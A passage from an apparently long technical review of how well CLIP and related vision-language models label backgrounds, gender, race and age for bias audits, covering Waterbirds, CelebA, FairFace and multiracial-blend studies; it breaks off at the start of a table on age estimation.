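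Lu and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin lesions. Some of the harmless lesions in the dataset have a coloured patch beside them, and a classifier can learn to treat the patch as a sign that a lesion is harmless. They labelled the photographs using BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images, with the prompts "There exists a color patch" and "There exists no color patch". Worst-group accuracy in diagnosing the lesions was 42.21% with no correction, 61.11% with BiomedCLIP's labels and 65.87% with the reference labels, so the model's labels were good enough to be useful. But the result comes from one attribute that is easy to see, and it doesn't measure how often the labels were right.

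### Larger models

Setlur and colleagues compared three sizes of CLIP (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14). When CLIP labeled the background, the gap between average and worst-group agreement shrank as the model got larger, which suggests that even larger models will be better annotators of this attribute. The gap didn't shrink when CLIP classified the birds instead.

The other evidence for an effect of size is weaker. Jiang and colleagues gained 3.9 points on the worst group in Waterbirds, 1.3 on CelebA and 0.4 on MetaShift by moving from the ResNet-50 to the ViT-L/14, but these encoders differ in design as well as size. In the experiments of Lu and colleagues, CLIP's labelling errors led to a larger loss with the ViT-L/14 (17.2 points) than with the smaller ViT-B/32 (10.1). The larger model's labels weren't necessarily worse, since the same error may do more damage with one encoder than with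 another. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a larger encoder will make up for a badly chosen prompt.

### Confidence thresholds

A researcher can also keep only the labels that CLIP assigns with high confidence. *A Self-Supervised Learning Pipeline for Demographically Fair Facial Attribute Classification* builds a validation set without human labels from a small subset of faces selected this way. The paper also warns that biases in the labelling model may persist in the results.

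A confidence threshold means little unless the softmax temperature $\tau$ is also given, because the temperature determines how far apart the similarities must be to meet it. With two prompts, a probability of at least 90% requires the similarities to differ by at least $\tau\ln 9$, or about $2.2\tau$. At a temperature of 0.01, the required difference is 0.022, so the gull in front of the forest, whose similarities differed by 0.02, would just miss the threshold. At a temperature of 0.002, the required difference is only about 0.0044, and the gull would pass.

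More seriously, a threshold removes more images from some groups than from others. Ghosal and Li attribute CLIP's errors for waterbirds on land to backgrounds that are hard to classify as land or water. In a simulation, they also found that a trained attribute classifier could be uncertain about images from the minority groups. If CLIP is also uncertain about such images, a threshold would discard them even though they are already scarce.

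Suppose a threshold removes half of the 56 waterbirds on land, and CLIP labels 26 of the remaining 28 correctly (the numbers are invented). Agreement on the remaining images rises from 84% to 93%. But the auditor now finds only 26 of the 56 images instead of 47, and those 26 have the clearest backgrounds. If the audited model reacts most strongly to clear backgrounds, its measured accuracy on the group will be too low. Reporting how many images of each class the threshold removed would at least let readers see the problem.

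### Clustering, classifier errors and small labelled samples

Jiang and colleagues compared prompting CLIP with the two approaches that don't need a named attribute. For clustering, they used k-means with as many clusters as attribute values. For the approach based on classifier errors, they assigned the unusual attribute value to the images in each class that a classifier got wrong, and the usual value to the rest. The table gives worst-group agreement for all three methods.

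| Method | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | MetaShift, ViT-L/14 | MetaShift, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | 17.9% | 57.1% | 62.4% | 95.5% | 13.3% | 16.8% |
| Classifier errors | 16.1% | 5.4% | 16.5% | 12.9% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| CLIP with prompts | 72.0% | 68.1% | 97.1% | 95.8% | 85.3% | 84.9% |

Most of the figures in the first two rows are below the 50% or so that random guessing would give in every group. In CelebA with the ResNet-50, the clusters evidently matched gender and did almost as well as the prompts. In MetaShift, the clusters probably separated cats from dogs. If they did so completely, every cat outdoors would be labeled "indoors". The results also vary a lot with the encoder, and the larger one did worse each time.

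The figures for classifier errors are low because a waterbird on land gets the label "land" only if the classifier mistakes it for a landbird. Agreement on this group therefore equals the classifier's error rate. If the 16.1% stands for 9 of the 56 training images, the classifier got only 9 of them wrong. With a network that has memorized its training images, the method would find no minority images. It would also be useless for auditing the same classifier, because the group "waterbirds on land" would contain only its mistakes, and the classifier's accuracy there would always be 0%.

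Methods that start with a few reference labels can match the reference labels more closely than CLIP does. Ghosal and Li trained a classifier to recognise the background using the 1,199 images in the Waterbirds validation set. It agreed with the reference labels at least 92.8% of the time in every group, while CLIP's lowest agreement in any group was 83.9%. With only 5% of the validation set, or about 60 images, the classifier's lowest agreement was 89.4%. CLIP did better on the two large groups. Its lowest agreement was also slightly higher than that of a semi-supervised method that used the same 60 or so labels, which fell to 83.7% for landbirds on land.

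Those 60 images were unusually informative, though, because the validation set splits each class evenly between the backgrounds. A random 60 from that set would include about 30 minority-group images, compared with about three in a random 60 from the training set.

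## Why background labels depend on the bird

CLIP recognises a land background less often behind a waterbird than behind a landbird, and the reverse is true for a water background. This is a *class-dependent error*, a labelling error whose rate for a given attribute value depends on the image's class. It differs from *random error*, which affects all images at the same rate, and from an overall *lean* towards one value, such as labelling every unclear background "water". The table gives the share of backgrounds mislabelled in each case. The first two rows use invented figures, and the third follows from Ghosal and Li's agreement figures.

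| Kind of error | Land behind landbird | Land behind waterbird | Water behind landbird | Water behind waterbird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error | 6% | 6% | 6% | 6% |
| Lean towards water | 10% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| CLIP on Waterbirds | 2.7% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 1.7% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation, even though the group of waterbirds on land has only 56 images. CLIP mislabelled nine of them, but it would have mislabelled only one or two at its error rate for landbirds on land. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in 10,000 times. CLIP also mislabelled 21 of the 184 landbirds on water, compared with about three expected at its error rate for waterbirds on water.

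The pattern is based on one set of labels, because only Ghosal and Li report all four groups. Setlur and colleagues' worst group probably consists of landbirds, but they don't say on which background. If Jiang and colleagues used the training set, their worst group has the usual pairing of bird and background, which would contradict the pattern.

The four error rates also allow a rough estimate of how much the bird matters. Suppose CLIP's label depends on a score $d$, with "water" for positive values and "land" for negative ones:

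$$d=\beta c+\gamma y+\varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, $y$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed variation between images with a standard deviation of 1. Each error rate therefore determines how far a group's average score is from zero. Replacing a landbird with a waterbird moves the average score by 0.94 on land and 0.91 on water, while changing the background moves it by 3.1. So the bird has about 30% as much influence as the background, and the scores have almost no overall lean toward land or water. The close match between 0.94 and 0.91 is partly luck, since the first figure has a standard error of about 0.2 because there are few waterbirds on land.

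### How the bird could affect the label

One explanation is *leakage*: the bird itself makes the image more similar to one of the background prompts. The argument has three premises.

CLIP compresses the whole image into one vector, with no separate part for the background. Balasubramanian and colleagues split the image vectors of CLIP and similar models into contributions from the models' components. They found that one component can carry several features, such as colour and location, and that one feature can depend on several components. The background label then depends on this mixed vector.

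Both background prompts contain the word "bird", so the mere presence of a bird should raise the image's similarity to both about equally and have little effect on the label. Leakage requires a waterbird to raise the image's similarity to the water prompt, relative to the forest prompt, more than a landbird does.

The second premise would explain why they do: captions often mention waterbirds and water together. This is plausible, but outsiders can't count the captions because OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) measures such associations in LAION-400M, another collection of image-text pairs from the web, using *pointwise mutual information*:

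$$\text{PMI}(c_1,c_2)=\log\frac{p(c_1,c_2)}{p(c_1)\,p(c_2)}$$

Here $p(c_1,c_2)$ is the share of captions that contain both concepts, and $p(c_1)$ and $p(c_2)$ are the shares that contain each one. The value is positive if the concepts appear together more often than they would if they were independent. Comparing the value for "gull" and "sea" with the value for "woodpecker" and "sea" would test the premise directly.

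Counting the captions that mention both a bird and its background could still miss part of the association between them. Someone who photographs gulls on a beach may write only "a day by the sea". Enough pictures like this could teach CLIP to connect the look of a gull with the word "sea", even if no caption mentions both.

The third premise is that such an association can change the answer to a question about something else in the picture. *When are Lemons Purple?* (2022) found this effect for colour. CLIP identified the colour of a single object almost perfectly, but it made systematic errors when the picture contained a second object. When it was tested on the colour of a lemon pictured with an eggplant, it tended to choose purple. According to the paper, the word "lemon" in the prompt already accounts for both the lemon and its yellow colour, so CLIP chooses "purple" because it best matches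 the remaining object, the eggplant.

The same could happen with a gull in front of a forest. The word "bird" describes the gull only vaguely, and "water" may match what "bird" leaves out. This is an analogy, though, because a background, unlike a colour, doesn't belong to the object. There is also evidence that the background can affect how CLIP labels the object. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) found that railway tracks strongly push CLIP towards answers such as "locomotive" or "bullet train", even when the picture shows an unrelated object. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that tracks and trains often appear together in the training data.

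If leakage works as it does with the lemon, naming the kind of bird in both prompts might reduce it. An auditor already knows the class, so the prompts for a waterbird could be "a waterbird in front of water" and "a waterbird in front of a forest". But "waterbird" might also account for some of the water in the picture, which would push the labels towards "forest". Setlur and colleagues used prompts of this kind but had CLIP choose the bird and the background together, so their results don't show how well it labels the background when the bird is given.

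### Could ambiguous backgrounds explain it?

Ghosal and Li instead attribute CLIP's low agreement on waterbirds on land to ambiguous backgrounds that simple prompts can't capture. They don't test this explanation, and they don't discuss landbirds on water, where CLIP also does much worse than on the two large groups.

Ambiguous backgrounds don't explain why CLIP's errors change with the bird, though they can explain why it mislabels some backgrounds. Suppose a tenth of the land photographs include a pond, and CLIP labels all of these "water". If the builders of Waterbirds chose land photographs without regard to the bird, CLIP would mislabel about 10% of the land backgrounds behind each kind of bird. Ambiguity would produce the observed pattern only if the builders had put waterbirds on more of the land photographs with ponds, and landbirds on more of the water photographs with a wide shore.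 Nothing in the published description of the dataset suggests that they did.

The size of the birds doesn't explain the pattern either. If waterbirds covered more of the picture, they would make both land and water harder to recognise, but CLIP makes its fewest errors on water behind waterbirds.

As a further check, the table shows how much more often each of Ghosal and Li's other labelling methods correctly identifies a background when the bird is a kind that usually appears there. For land, this is the agreement on landbird images minus the agreement on waterbird images, and for water it is the reverse.

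| Labelling method | Land: advantage of the usual bird | Water: advantage of the usual bird |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with prompts | 13.4 points | 9.7 points |
| Classifier trained on the whole validation set | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Semi-supervised method, whole validation set | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| Classifier trained on 5% of the validation set | −7.0 | −3.4 |
| Semi-supervised method, 5% of the validation set | −7.4 | −1.8 |

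None of the other methods has an advantage close to CLIP's, and the two that used the fewest labels show the opposite pattern. A 2-point advantage on land amounts to about one of the 56 waterbirds there. These methods labelled the background correctly for 51 to 54 of these 56 birds, so the backgrounds are not unusually hard to recognise.

CLIP's errors may depend on the bird because, in the photographs CLIP learned from, the bird was probably a clue to the background. The trained methods' labelled examples came from the evenly split validation set, where the bird gave no such clue. These methods can also learn how the dataset separates land from water, which helps with mixed scenes. That could explain their higher agreement on the small groups, but it doesn't explain why CLIP's errors depend on the bird.

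Ambiguity and leakage can also combine. If the bird shifts the score slightly, it changes the label only when the background alone gives a score near zero. A dense forest is still labeled "forest" with a gull in front of it, but the gull may change the label of a forest with a pond to "water". Leakage would then cause errors only on ambiguous backgrounds, in a direction that depends on the bird. People might label some of these images the same way, since a duck makes the pond behind it seem more important.

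### A theory of CLIP's training

Setlur and colleagues use a simplified mathematical model to explain why CLIP can be poor at the class and good at the spurious attribute. The class $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The attribute $c$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise, so $p$ would be 0.95 for the Waterbirds training set. An image consists of three parts:

$$x_r\sim N(y,\sigma_r^2),\qquad x_c=c,\qquad x_n\sim N(0,\sigma_n^2 I)$$

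The *robust feature* $x_r$, like the shape of the bird, depends only on the class but varies from image to image. The *spurious feature* $x_c$ gives the attribute exactly, and $x_n$ is irrelevant noise. There are only four possible texts, one for each value of the class and one for each value of the attribute. The text "waterbird" comes with a random image of a waterbird, and the text "water" with a random image that has a water background.

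An image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\omega$ then learn by minimising a *contrastive loss*, a simplified version of CLIP's training objective:

$$-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[\phi(x)^\top\omega(t)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{independent}}\left[\left(\phi(x)^\top\omega(t)\right)^2\right]$$

The first average is over matching image-text pairs, and the second is over images and texts drawn separately. The theorems cover only linear encoders.

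In Theorem 4.2, the text encoder learns to map "waterbird" and "water" to the same vector because the two texts are paired with nearly the same images. The image encoder learns to combine $x_r$ and $x_c$, with more weight on $x_c$ when $x_r$ is noisy. A stronger correlation between class and attribute increases that weight further.

Theorem 4.1 gives the consequences for zero-shot classification. If $\sigma_r$ is large enough, the error rates on the worst group are

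$$\text{class: }\tfrac12\operatorname{erfc}(-c_1\sigma_r),\qquad \text{attribute: }\tfrac12\operatorname{erfc}(c_2\sigma_r)$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The function erfc falls from 2 to 0 as its input increases and equals 1 at zero. The class error is therefore above 50%, which is worse than guessing, while the attribute error is small in every group. Even unlimited training data doesn't help, because the encoders have learned the correlation correctly.

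*Calibrating Multi-modal Representations* (You, Min and colleagues, 2024) provides further evidence for the claim about the image encoder. It plots CLIP's vectors for Waterbirds images in two dimensions, and the points separate clearly by background but poorly by bird. Its heat maps for a CLIP ResNet-50 also show that the last layer often concentrates on a small part of the background. These results fit an encoder that gives more weight to the background, but they can't rule out a smaller influence from the bird.

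The claim about the text encoder is too strong for the real CLIP. If "waterbird" and "water" had the same vector, and "landbird" and "land" did too, CLIP's class prediction would always match its background prediction. For a waterbird on land or a landbird on water, exactly one prediction would be right, so the two accuracies in each of these minority groups would add up to 100%. Setlur and colleagues report at least 90.55% background accuracy in every group, so class accuracy in the minority groups would be at most 9.45%. But CLIP's class accuracy was at least 59.38% in every group.

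The theory also doesn't predict the class-dependent errors on Waterbirds. Theorem 4.1 only limits the size of the attribute error, and $x_c$ is always exact, so the model contains no ambiguous backgrounds. The proof puts the largest attribute error among images whose class and attribute agree, the opposite of Ghosal and Li's result.

That part of the proof may contain a mistake. It gives $x_r$ a negative weight in the classification score, but the weight in Theorem 4.2 is positive. With a positive weight, a waterbird pushes the score towards "water", and the attribute errors concentrate in the minority groups, as they do on Waterbirds. The positive weight is also more plausible because $x_r$ and $x_c$ are both positive on average in the images that accompany "waterbird" or "water". A corrected version of the theory might therefore predict leakage. It would still treat the two minority groups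 alike, so it couldn't explain the difference between waterbirds on land and landbirds on water (16.1% against 11.4%), though that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

### Swapping or removing the bird

An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the background fixed and changing the bird. The experimenter would paste a gull onto photographs of lakes, use CLIP to label the backgrounds, and then repeat this with a sparrow of the same size in the same place. If only ambiguity matters, the two sets of labels should agree apart from small random differences. If the bird affects the label, CLIP should label the background "land" more often with the sparrow.

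The original photographs, with no bird pasted onto them, provide a third comparison. If the earlier estimate is right and an empty scene scores halfway between scenes with the two kinds of bird, CLIP should correctly label about 93% of land photographs and 95% of water photographs.

No published study appears to have replaced the bird while keeping the background fixed and then scored CLIP's background labels. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) does the reverse with Waterbirds to test how a classifier uses the background to identify the bird. It keeps each bird's position, size and outline fixed and replaces the background with one from the opposite category, taken from the same data split and chosen independently of the bird's class. The same procedure would work for replacing the bird instead.

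A similar experiment with people shows how strongly the background can affect CLIP. *Seeing Beyond the Scene* (2025) used videos that place a person doing one action against the background of another, and gave CLIP the middle frame and 400 actions to choose from. CLIP chose the person's action in 4.32% of cases and the background's action in 15.07%. When the background came from weather forecasts, CLIP chose "presenting weather forecast" 89.09% of the time. The person still had some influence, since random guessing would pick the person's action only 0.25% of the time. But the prompts named actions rather than places, so the experiment doesn't measure how the person affects a background label.

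Masking out the bird is riskier than using the original photograph. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) tested a trained bird classifier on 1,000 Waterbirds test images with the main segments masked out, supposedly leaving only the background. The classifier predicted "waterbird" for 97.3% of the waterbirds on water but only 69.7% of the landbirds on water. If only the water had been visible, the two rates should have been about the same. On land, it predicted "landbird" for 90.6% of the landbirds and 65.5% of the waterbirds. The masks came from the classifier's own processing of the image and probably left parts of the bird or its outline visible.

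The results in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) suggest the same problem. For animals photographed against backgrounds that are rare for them, a CLIP model identified 68.04% from the full image and 52.96% from the background alone. An unusual background shouldn't be enough to identify an animal that often, so some of the accuracy probably came from traces of the animal. Masking out the bird to test CLIP's background labels could therefore still leave information about the bird in the image.

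Researchers can also remove information from CLIP's vectors instead of from the picture. *Refining Skewed Perceptions in Vision-Language Contrastive Models through Visual Representations* (2024) removed the direction of each background photograph's vector from the vector of the combined image of bird and background. With a vision transformer, worst-group accuracy on the birds was 55.45%, compared with 42.68% after removing the direction of a random scene photograph's vector.

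Balasubramanian and colleagues instead replaced the contributions of ten components of a CLIP model with averages. These components were associated with location but not with birds. On the version of Waterbirds without extra birds in the backgrounds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 50.7% to 74.4%. Both methods remove the background to get better bird labels. Removing the bird's direction instead, or the components associated with birds, and then scoring the background labels would test for leakage without leaving an outline in the picture. It might also remove some background information, since CLIP doesn't store it separately from information about the bird.

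An auditor who chooses a "less biased" version of CLIP to label backgrounds could end up with one that barely recognises them. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) retrained CLIP's image encoder to ignore backgrounds, which improved its classification of birds. But the new encoder's accuracy collapsed on photographs of scenes such as oceans and attics.

### Would a larger model solve the problem?

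A much larger study gives some reason to doubt that the improvement Setlur and colleagues saw with larger CLIP models will continue. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* tested 194 models on UrbanCars, a dataset of composite pictures that each show a car, a background and a second object. The background and object can match the type of car, as when a country car appears in the countryside next to a cow, or conflict with it.

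The study measured how closely the ranking of models by size matched their ranking by accuracy. This *rank correlation* was 0.52 when the background and the object both matched the car, but only 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The study suggests that larger models make better use of context, which helps only when the context agrees with the answer. When the prompts name backgrounds, the bird becomes part of the context. A larger model might therefore be better at recognising backgrounds in general but still rely on the bird when the background is unclear.

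The training data had a more consistent effect. The rank correlation between accuracy and the amount of training data was 0.53 when everything matched and 0.54 when everything conflicted. Data selection also seemed to matter. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, a curated collection, averaged 78.7% worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for a less selective collection of similar size. Models trained on OpenAI's original CLIP data averaged 48.7%, one of the lowest results. If leakage comes from associations in the training data, changing the data may reduce it more than enlarging the model.

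This evidence is indirect because the study tested how the models labeled the cars, not the backgrounds. Researchers could use the same pictures with prompts for an urban and a rural background to check whether each of the 194 models mislabels city streets more often behind a pickup truck than behind a sports car.

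## Gender, race and age labels and who gets mislabelled

Labels for people are harder to check than whether a bird is in front of water, because a photograph only shows how someone looks. *Self-described* gender or race is what people say about themselves, while *perceived* gender or race is what an observer concludes from their appearance. The two can differ without either being a mistake. A model returns the best match among the categories in its prompts, which is useful only as an estimate of one of these two. Age is simpler because a date of birth determines it, although people can look older or younger than they are.

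Which label an audit needs depends on its question.

| Question | Label needed |
|---|---|
| Does a hair-colour classifier respond to signs of gender in the picture? | Perceived gender |
| Does a passport gate reject women more often than men? | Self-described gender |
| Does a system that ranks profile photos favour people who look White? | Perceived race |
| Does the same system disadvantage people who identify as Black? | Self-described race |
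| Does an age check fail more often for people over 70? | Actual age |

If most observers would take a short-haired woman for a man, "male" is the useful label for testing whether the hair-colour classifier treats people who look like men differently, because the classifier has only her picture. At the passport gate, using the same label would mean counting her rejection as a man's.

CelebA's reference labels record what somebody saw in a picture, so matching them mostly shows that a model can estimate perceived gender. CLIP's labels seem to follow observers' impressions. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (2024) compares CLIP models with people's impressions of faces on 34 attributes. The models matched people most closely on visible attributes that a society broadly agrees on, such as gender, age and happiness.

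### People who fit neither prompt

With the prompts "male" and "female", CLIP gives everyone one of the two labels, including people who describe themselves as neither. Soft labels don't solve this. A value near 50% means the picture fits both prompts about equally well, perhaps because it is blurred or shows the back of a head. A non-binary person may get 99% for one gender.

An audit that labels everyone "male" or "female" can't show the error rate for non-binary people separately. In an invented example, a test set contains 980 men and women and 20 non-binary people, and a classifier makes errors on 5% of the men and women but on half of the non-binary people. If CLIP divides everyone evenly between "male" and "female", each group of 500 has an error rate of about 6%. The audit would show no gap, although the error rate for non-binary people is ten times that for men and women.

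The list of options can also affect how a model labels people the list wasn't designed for. Radford and colleagues had CLIP classify 10,000 images from FairFace, a set of face images labelled by gender, race and age. The options were 14 combinations of race and gender, three crime-related categories such as "thief", and four non-human ones such as "animal". CLIP put 35.0% of children aged 3 to 9 into a crime-related or non-human category. When the researchers added the option "child", the figure fell to 4.3%. For those aged 10 to 19, it fell from 29.5% to 14.7%.

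Generative models can have a similar problem when a picture doesn't show someone's gender. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, tested four models on more than 800 such images from 15 occupations, including workers in full gear and people seen from behind. With slight pressure from the prompt, the models defaulted to "male", even for occupations strongly associated with women. They often did so even when their internal activations were closer to a female association.

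The images contain no right answer, so there is no error rate to report. These models defaulted to "male" even when the job was stereotypically female. If the job affected the label as the bird seems to in Waterbirds, it would have pushed the label towards "female". An auditor therefore can't predict from stereotypes alone who will be mislabelled. Allowing the answer "cannot tell" would avoid forcing a guess, but the auditor would then have to report how many people received it.

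### What CLIP did on FairFace in 2021

FairFace contains more than 100,000 faces from sources such as tweets and press photographs. Crowd workers sorted them into two genders, seven race categories and nine age bands, so its labels also record how people perceived the faces. Radford and colleagues tested the original CLIP on FairFace both zero-shot, using only prompts, and with a simple classifier trained on CLIP's image vectors and FairFace's labels.

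| Label and method | Agreement for White faces | Agreement for all other faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender, zero-shot | 95.9% | 97.2% |
| Gender, trained classifier | 96.5% | 97.7% |
| Race, zero-shot | 58.3% | 91.3% |
| Race, trained classifier | 93.4% | 92.8% |
| Age, zero-shot | 57.1% | 54.3% |
| Age, trained classifier | 63.8% | 63.1% |

Zero-shot agreement on gender was above 95% for both men and women in every race category, and was lowest for White women (95.3%).

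The low zero-shot figure for White faces comes more from the prompts than from the image vectors. The trained classifier used the same kind of vectors and reached 93.4%, so they contain most of the information needed to reproduce FairFace's label. For age, even the trained classifier matched fewer than two-thirds of the labels. Many of the misses may fall in neighbouring age bands, and the crowd workers were themselves estimating ages from photographs.

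CLIP's 42% error rate for White faces on FairFace matters most in a mostly White dataset. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people are White and CLIP makes errors at the same rate. It would label about 334 White people as non-White, along with at most 200 people who actually are non-White. More than 60% of those labelled non-White would therefore be White.

### Multiracial faces

Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022), in *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, saw the FairFace result as a possible sign of *hypodescent*, the practice of assigning people of mixed ancestry to the minority or less advantaged group. They tested this with the Chicago Face Database, which contains studio portraits of 597 volunteers who stated their own race or ethnicity. They used an image generator to blend portraits of Asian, Black and Latino people into portraits of White people of the same gender in steps of 5%, making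 1,000 series for each combination. CLIP (ViT-B/32) then compared each image with two prompts of the form "a photo of a [race or ethnicity] person".

The table gives the share of images that CLIP matched to the minority label instead of "White".

| Blend | 75% minority portrait | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian–White women | 98.6% | 89.1% | 52.7% |
| Latina–White women | 92.2% | 75.8% | 50.3% |
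| Black–White women | 97.6% | 69.7% | 18.6% |
| Asian–White men | 84.4% | 47.2% | 11.1% |
| Latino–White men | 77.4% | 45.2% | 19.9% |
| Black–White men | 96.5% | 53.8% | 10.8% |

CLIP's choice of label for an evenly blended image depends strongly on gender. It labelled nearly nine in ten Asian–White blends of women as Asian, compared with fewer than half of those of men. These aren't error rates, because neither prompt is correct for an even blend. But if CLIP treated real people the same way, an audit comparing "Asian women" with "Asian men" would define the two groups differently.

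Wolfe and colleagues also found a likely mechanism. Similarity to the "White" prompt hardly changed as the blend changed, while similarity to the minority prompt varied much more. Across the images, similarity to "White" also correlated strongly with similarity to a prompt that described a person without mentioning race (0.60 to 0.82, compared with 0.11 to 0.40 for the minority prompts). CLIP seems to treat White as the default, possibly because captions mention race less often when the person is White.

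The "White" prompt therefore acts almost like a fixed threshold that the minority prompt has to exceed. A different wording could raise or lower that threshold, so the percentages in the table apply to these prompts and this encoder. The direction of the effect is probably more general. The chart in the 2024 comparison with human impressions appears to rank attributes by agreement, with "Asian" and "Hispanic" near the top and "White" in the bottom third.

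Psychologists using similar blends have found hypodescent in people too, but the effect was stronger for men than for women, the reverse of CLIP's pattern. CLIP's labels would therefore differ systematically from those of human observers, which is a problem even for an auditor who only wants perceived race.

Adding "mixed race" as a third prompt is of limited help. In the series of Black–White men, CLIP matched the intermediate blends more closely to "mixed race" than to "Black" or "White". But if CLIP recognised a mixture, the similarity to "mixed race" should have peaked at the even blend, and instead it rose and fell with the similarity to "Black". Real multiracial people also vary far more than these artificial blends of two studio portraits.

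### Why CelebA is an easy test

CLIP's gender labels match CelebA's at least 95% of the time in every group, but CelebA's pictures are of celebrities, and many are posed and professionally lit. When Radford and colleagues tested CLIP on photographs of members of the US Congress, it labelled every person's gender correctly. They suggest it did better there than on FairFace because the pictures were sharp and the people were clearly centred. Such pictures are less common in security camera footage and family albums.

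CLIP may also recognise the celebrities in CelebA. In a test that Radford and colleagues ran to study surveillance, the ViT-L/14 model chose the right name for a CelebA picture 59.2% of the time from 100 names and 43.3% of the time from 1,000. If CLIP has learned from captions which actress a face belongs to, it can use her identity to label her gender without relying on her hair or clothes, but it can't do this for a stranger.

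Results from CelebA may not carry over to other datasets, even when the portraits are good. In *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) trained a small network on CelebA's gender labels and tested it on 1,204 sharp, evenly lit portraits of parliament members from three African and three European countries. The network was right for 97.5% of light-skinned men and 86.8% of light-skinned women, but only 70.5% of dark-skinned women.

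That network was much weaker than CLIP, and CLIP's FairFace results don't show the same gap. Its zero-shot labels were right for 97.1% of Black women. A smaller CLIP model did worse on Black faces than on others. Bakker, Bernardy and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reproducibility of "FairCLIP"*, tested gender prediction on 10,954 FairFace images with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP. They measured *AUC*, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for "female" than a randomly chosen man. Guessing would give 50%. The AUC was 95.0% for Black faces and between 97.7% and 99.3% for the other six race categories.

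### Short hair, make-up and neckties

Muthukumar and colleagues also tested IBM's commercial gender classifier as it was in August 2018. It correctly classified 82.5% of dark-skinned women and at least 98.5% of people in each of the other three groups. They noticed that 29 of the 33 dark-skinned women it misclassified had short hair, so they sorted all the women by hair length.

| Hair length | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women |
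|---|---|---|
| Short | 75% | 90% |
| Long | 92% | 99.5% |

The published figures are not fully consistent. The paper reports that 46% of light-skinned women had short hair. If the classifier was wrong about a tenth of them, its accuracy for all light-skinned women could be at most 95.4%, but the paper reports 98.5%. For dark-skinned women, the 29 errors imply an accuracy of about 81% for those with short hair, not 75%. The classifier was evidently less accurate for women with short hair, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

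Muthukumar and colleagues nevertheless reject hair length as the reason the classifier did worse on dark-skinned women. They tested two other classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair, and the gap remained. One was about 66% accurate for dark-skinned women, 80% for light-skinned women and over 90% for men. Skin tone alone didn't explain the gap either. Lightening the skin in the portraits of 212 dark-skinned women corrected only five or nine errors, depending on the method.

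The cropping experiment shows that a gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women can arise even when hair is cropped out of the images. It doesn't show that IBM's classifier made no use of hair, since a classifier could rely on hair length and also be less accurate on dark-skinned women for another reason. The researchers found that make-up on the lips and eyes was a strong cue for "woman" in their CelebA-trained network, so a woman with short hair and no make-up would lack both cues.

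Long-haired men may be prone to the opposite error, but this study couldn't test that because every man in it had short hair. Testing CLIP for it would require sorting pictures of men by hair length and comparing the error rates. The men shouldn't be famous, so that CLIP can't rely on recognising them.

Objects associated with one gender raise the same issue as the gull in front of a forest. In *Vision-Language Models Performing Zero-Shot Tasks Exhibit Gender-based Disparities*, Hall and colleagues (2023) found that models show gender bias in zero-shot tasks such as classifying images and detecting objects. Their result concerns how a person's gender affects other labels, while an auditor needs to know how other things in the image affect the gender label. The result makes it plausible that an object such as a necktie affects the gender label, but it doesn't measure errors in that label.

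The congressional photographs suggest that such associations don't matter much when the face is clear. CLIP labelled everyone's gender correctly, even though it attached labels such as "blonde" more often to women and, with a lower threshold, "necktie" more often to men. A necktie may matter more when the face is small, blurred or turned away, just as the bird may matter more when the background is mixed. Editing a necktie into and out of the same pictures would test this.

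### Young children

Gender prediction gets much worse for children. In the experiment by Bakker and colleagues, the AUC varied more with age than with race.

| Age | AUC for gender |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 88.5% |
| 3–9 | 91.5% |
| 10–19 | 94.2% |
| 20–59 (four bands) | 99.1–99.5% |
| 60–69 | 98.1% |
| 70 and over | 97.1% |

Bakker and colleagues had first fine-tuned CLIP on 11,000 FairFace images, with captions stating each person's age, race and gender. Without that fine-tuning, CLIP would probably do no better. They also tried a training method meant to make the results more equal across ages and races, but the AUC for the youngest children stayed at 88.4%.

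A model can have a high AUC and still mislabel many people if its cut-off is bad. For example, if it gave all toddlers a low score for "female" but gave girls slightly higher scores than boys, the AUC would be high even though the model labelled every girl "male". Bakker and colleagues also report the *difference in equalised odds*, which depends on the final labels. It is usually defined as the largest gap between any two groups in the share of women, or of men, that the model mislabels. Between age bands it was 33.7 percentage points. If they used that definition, the model mislabelled at least a third of one gender in at least one age band, probably one of the youngest.

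Some of these apparent errors may be the crowd workers' mistakes, since people often judge a baby's gender from clothes and can't always tell. Neither the crowd workers' labels nor CLIP's would be a good source for an audit that needs children's actual gender. Tests on CelebA reveal little of this problem because the dataset contains few toddlers.

### Age and gender labels from generative models

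Models have trouble placing older people in the right age group. *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (Elobaid, 2026) tested four generative models that accept images, sound and text. The images came from two sets of videos of ordinary people, Casual Conversations versions 1 and 2, with 120 samples for each age group and gender. Elobaid asked each model for an age in years and counted the answer as correct if it was within five years of the dataset's label. The results for version 1 include the following.

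| Model | Ages 18–29 | Ages 40–49 | Age 70 and over | Most common answer for people over 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
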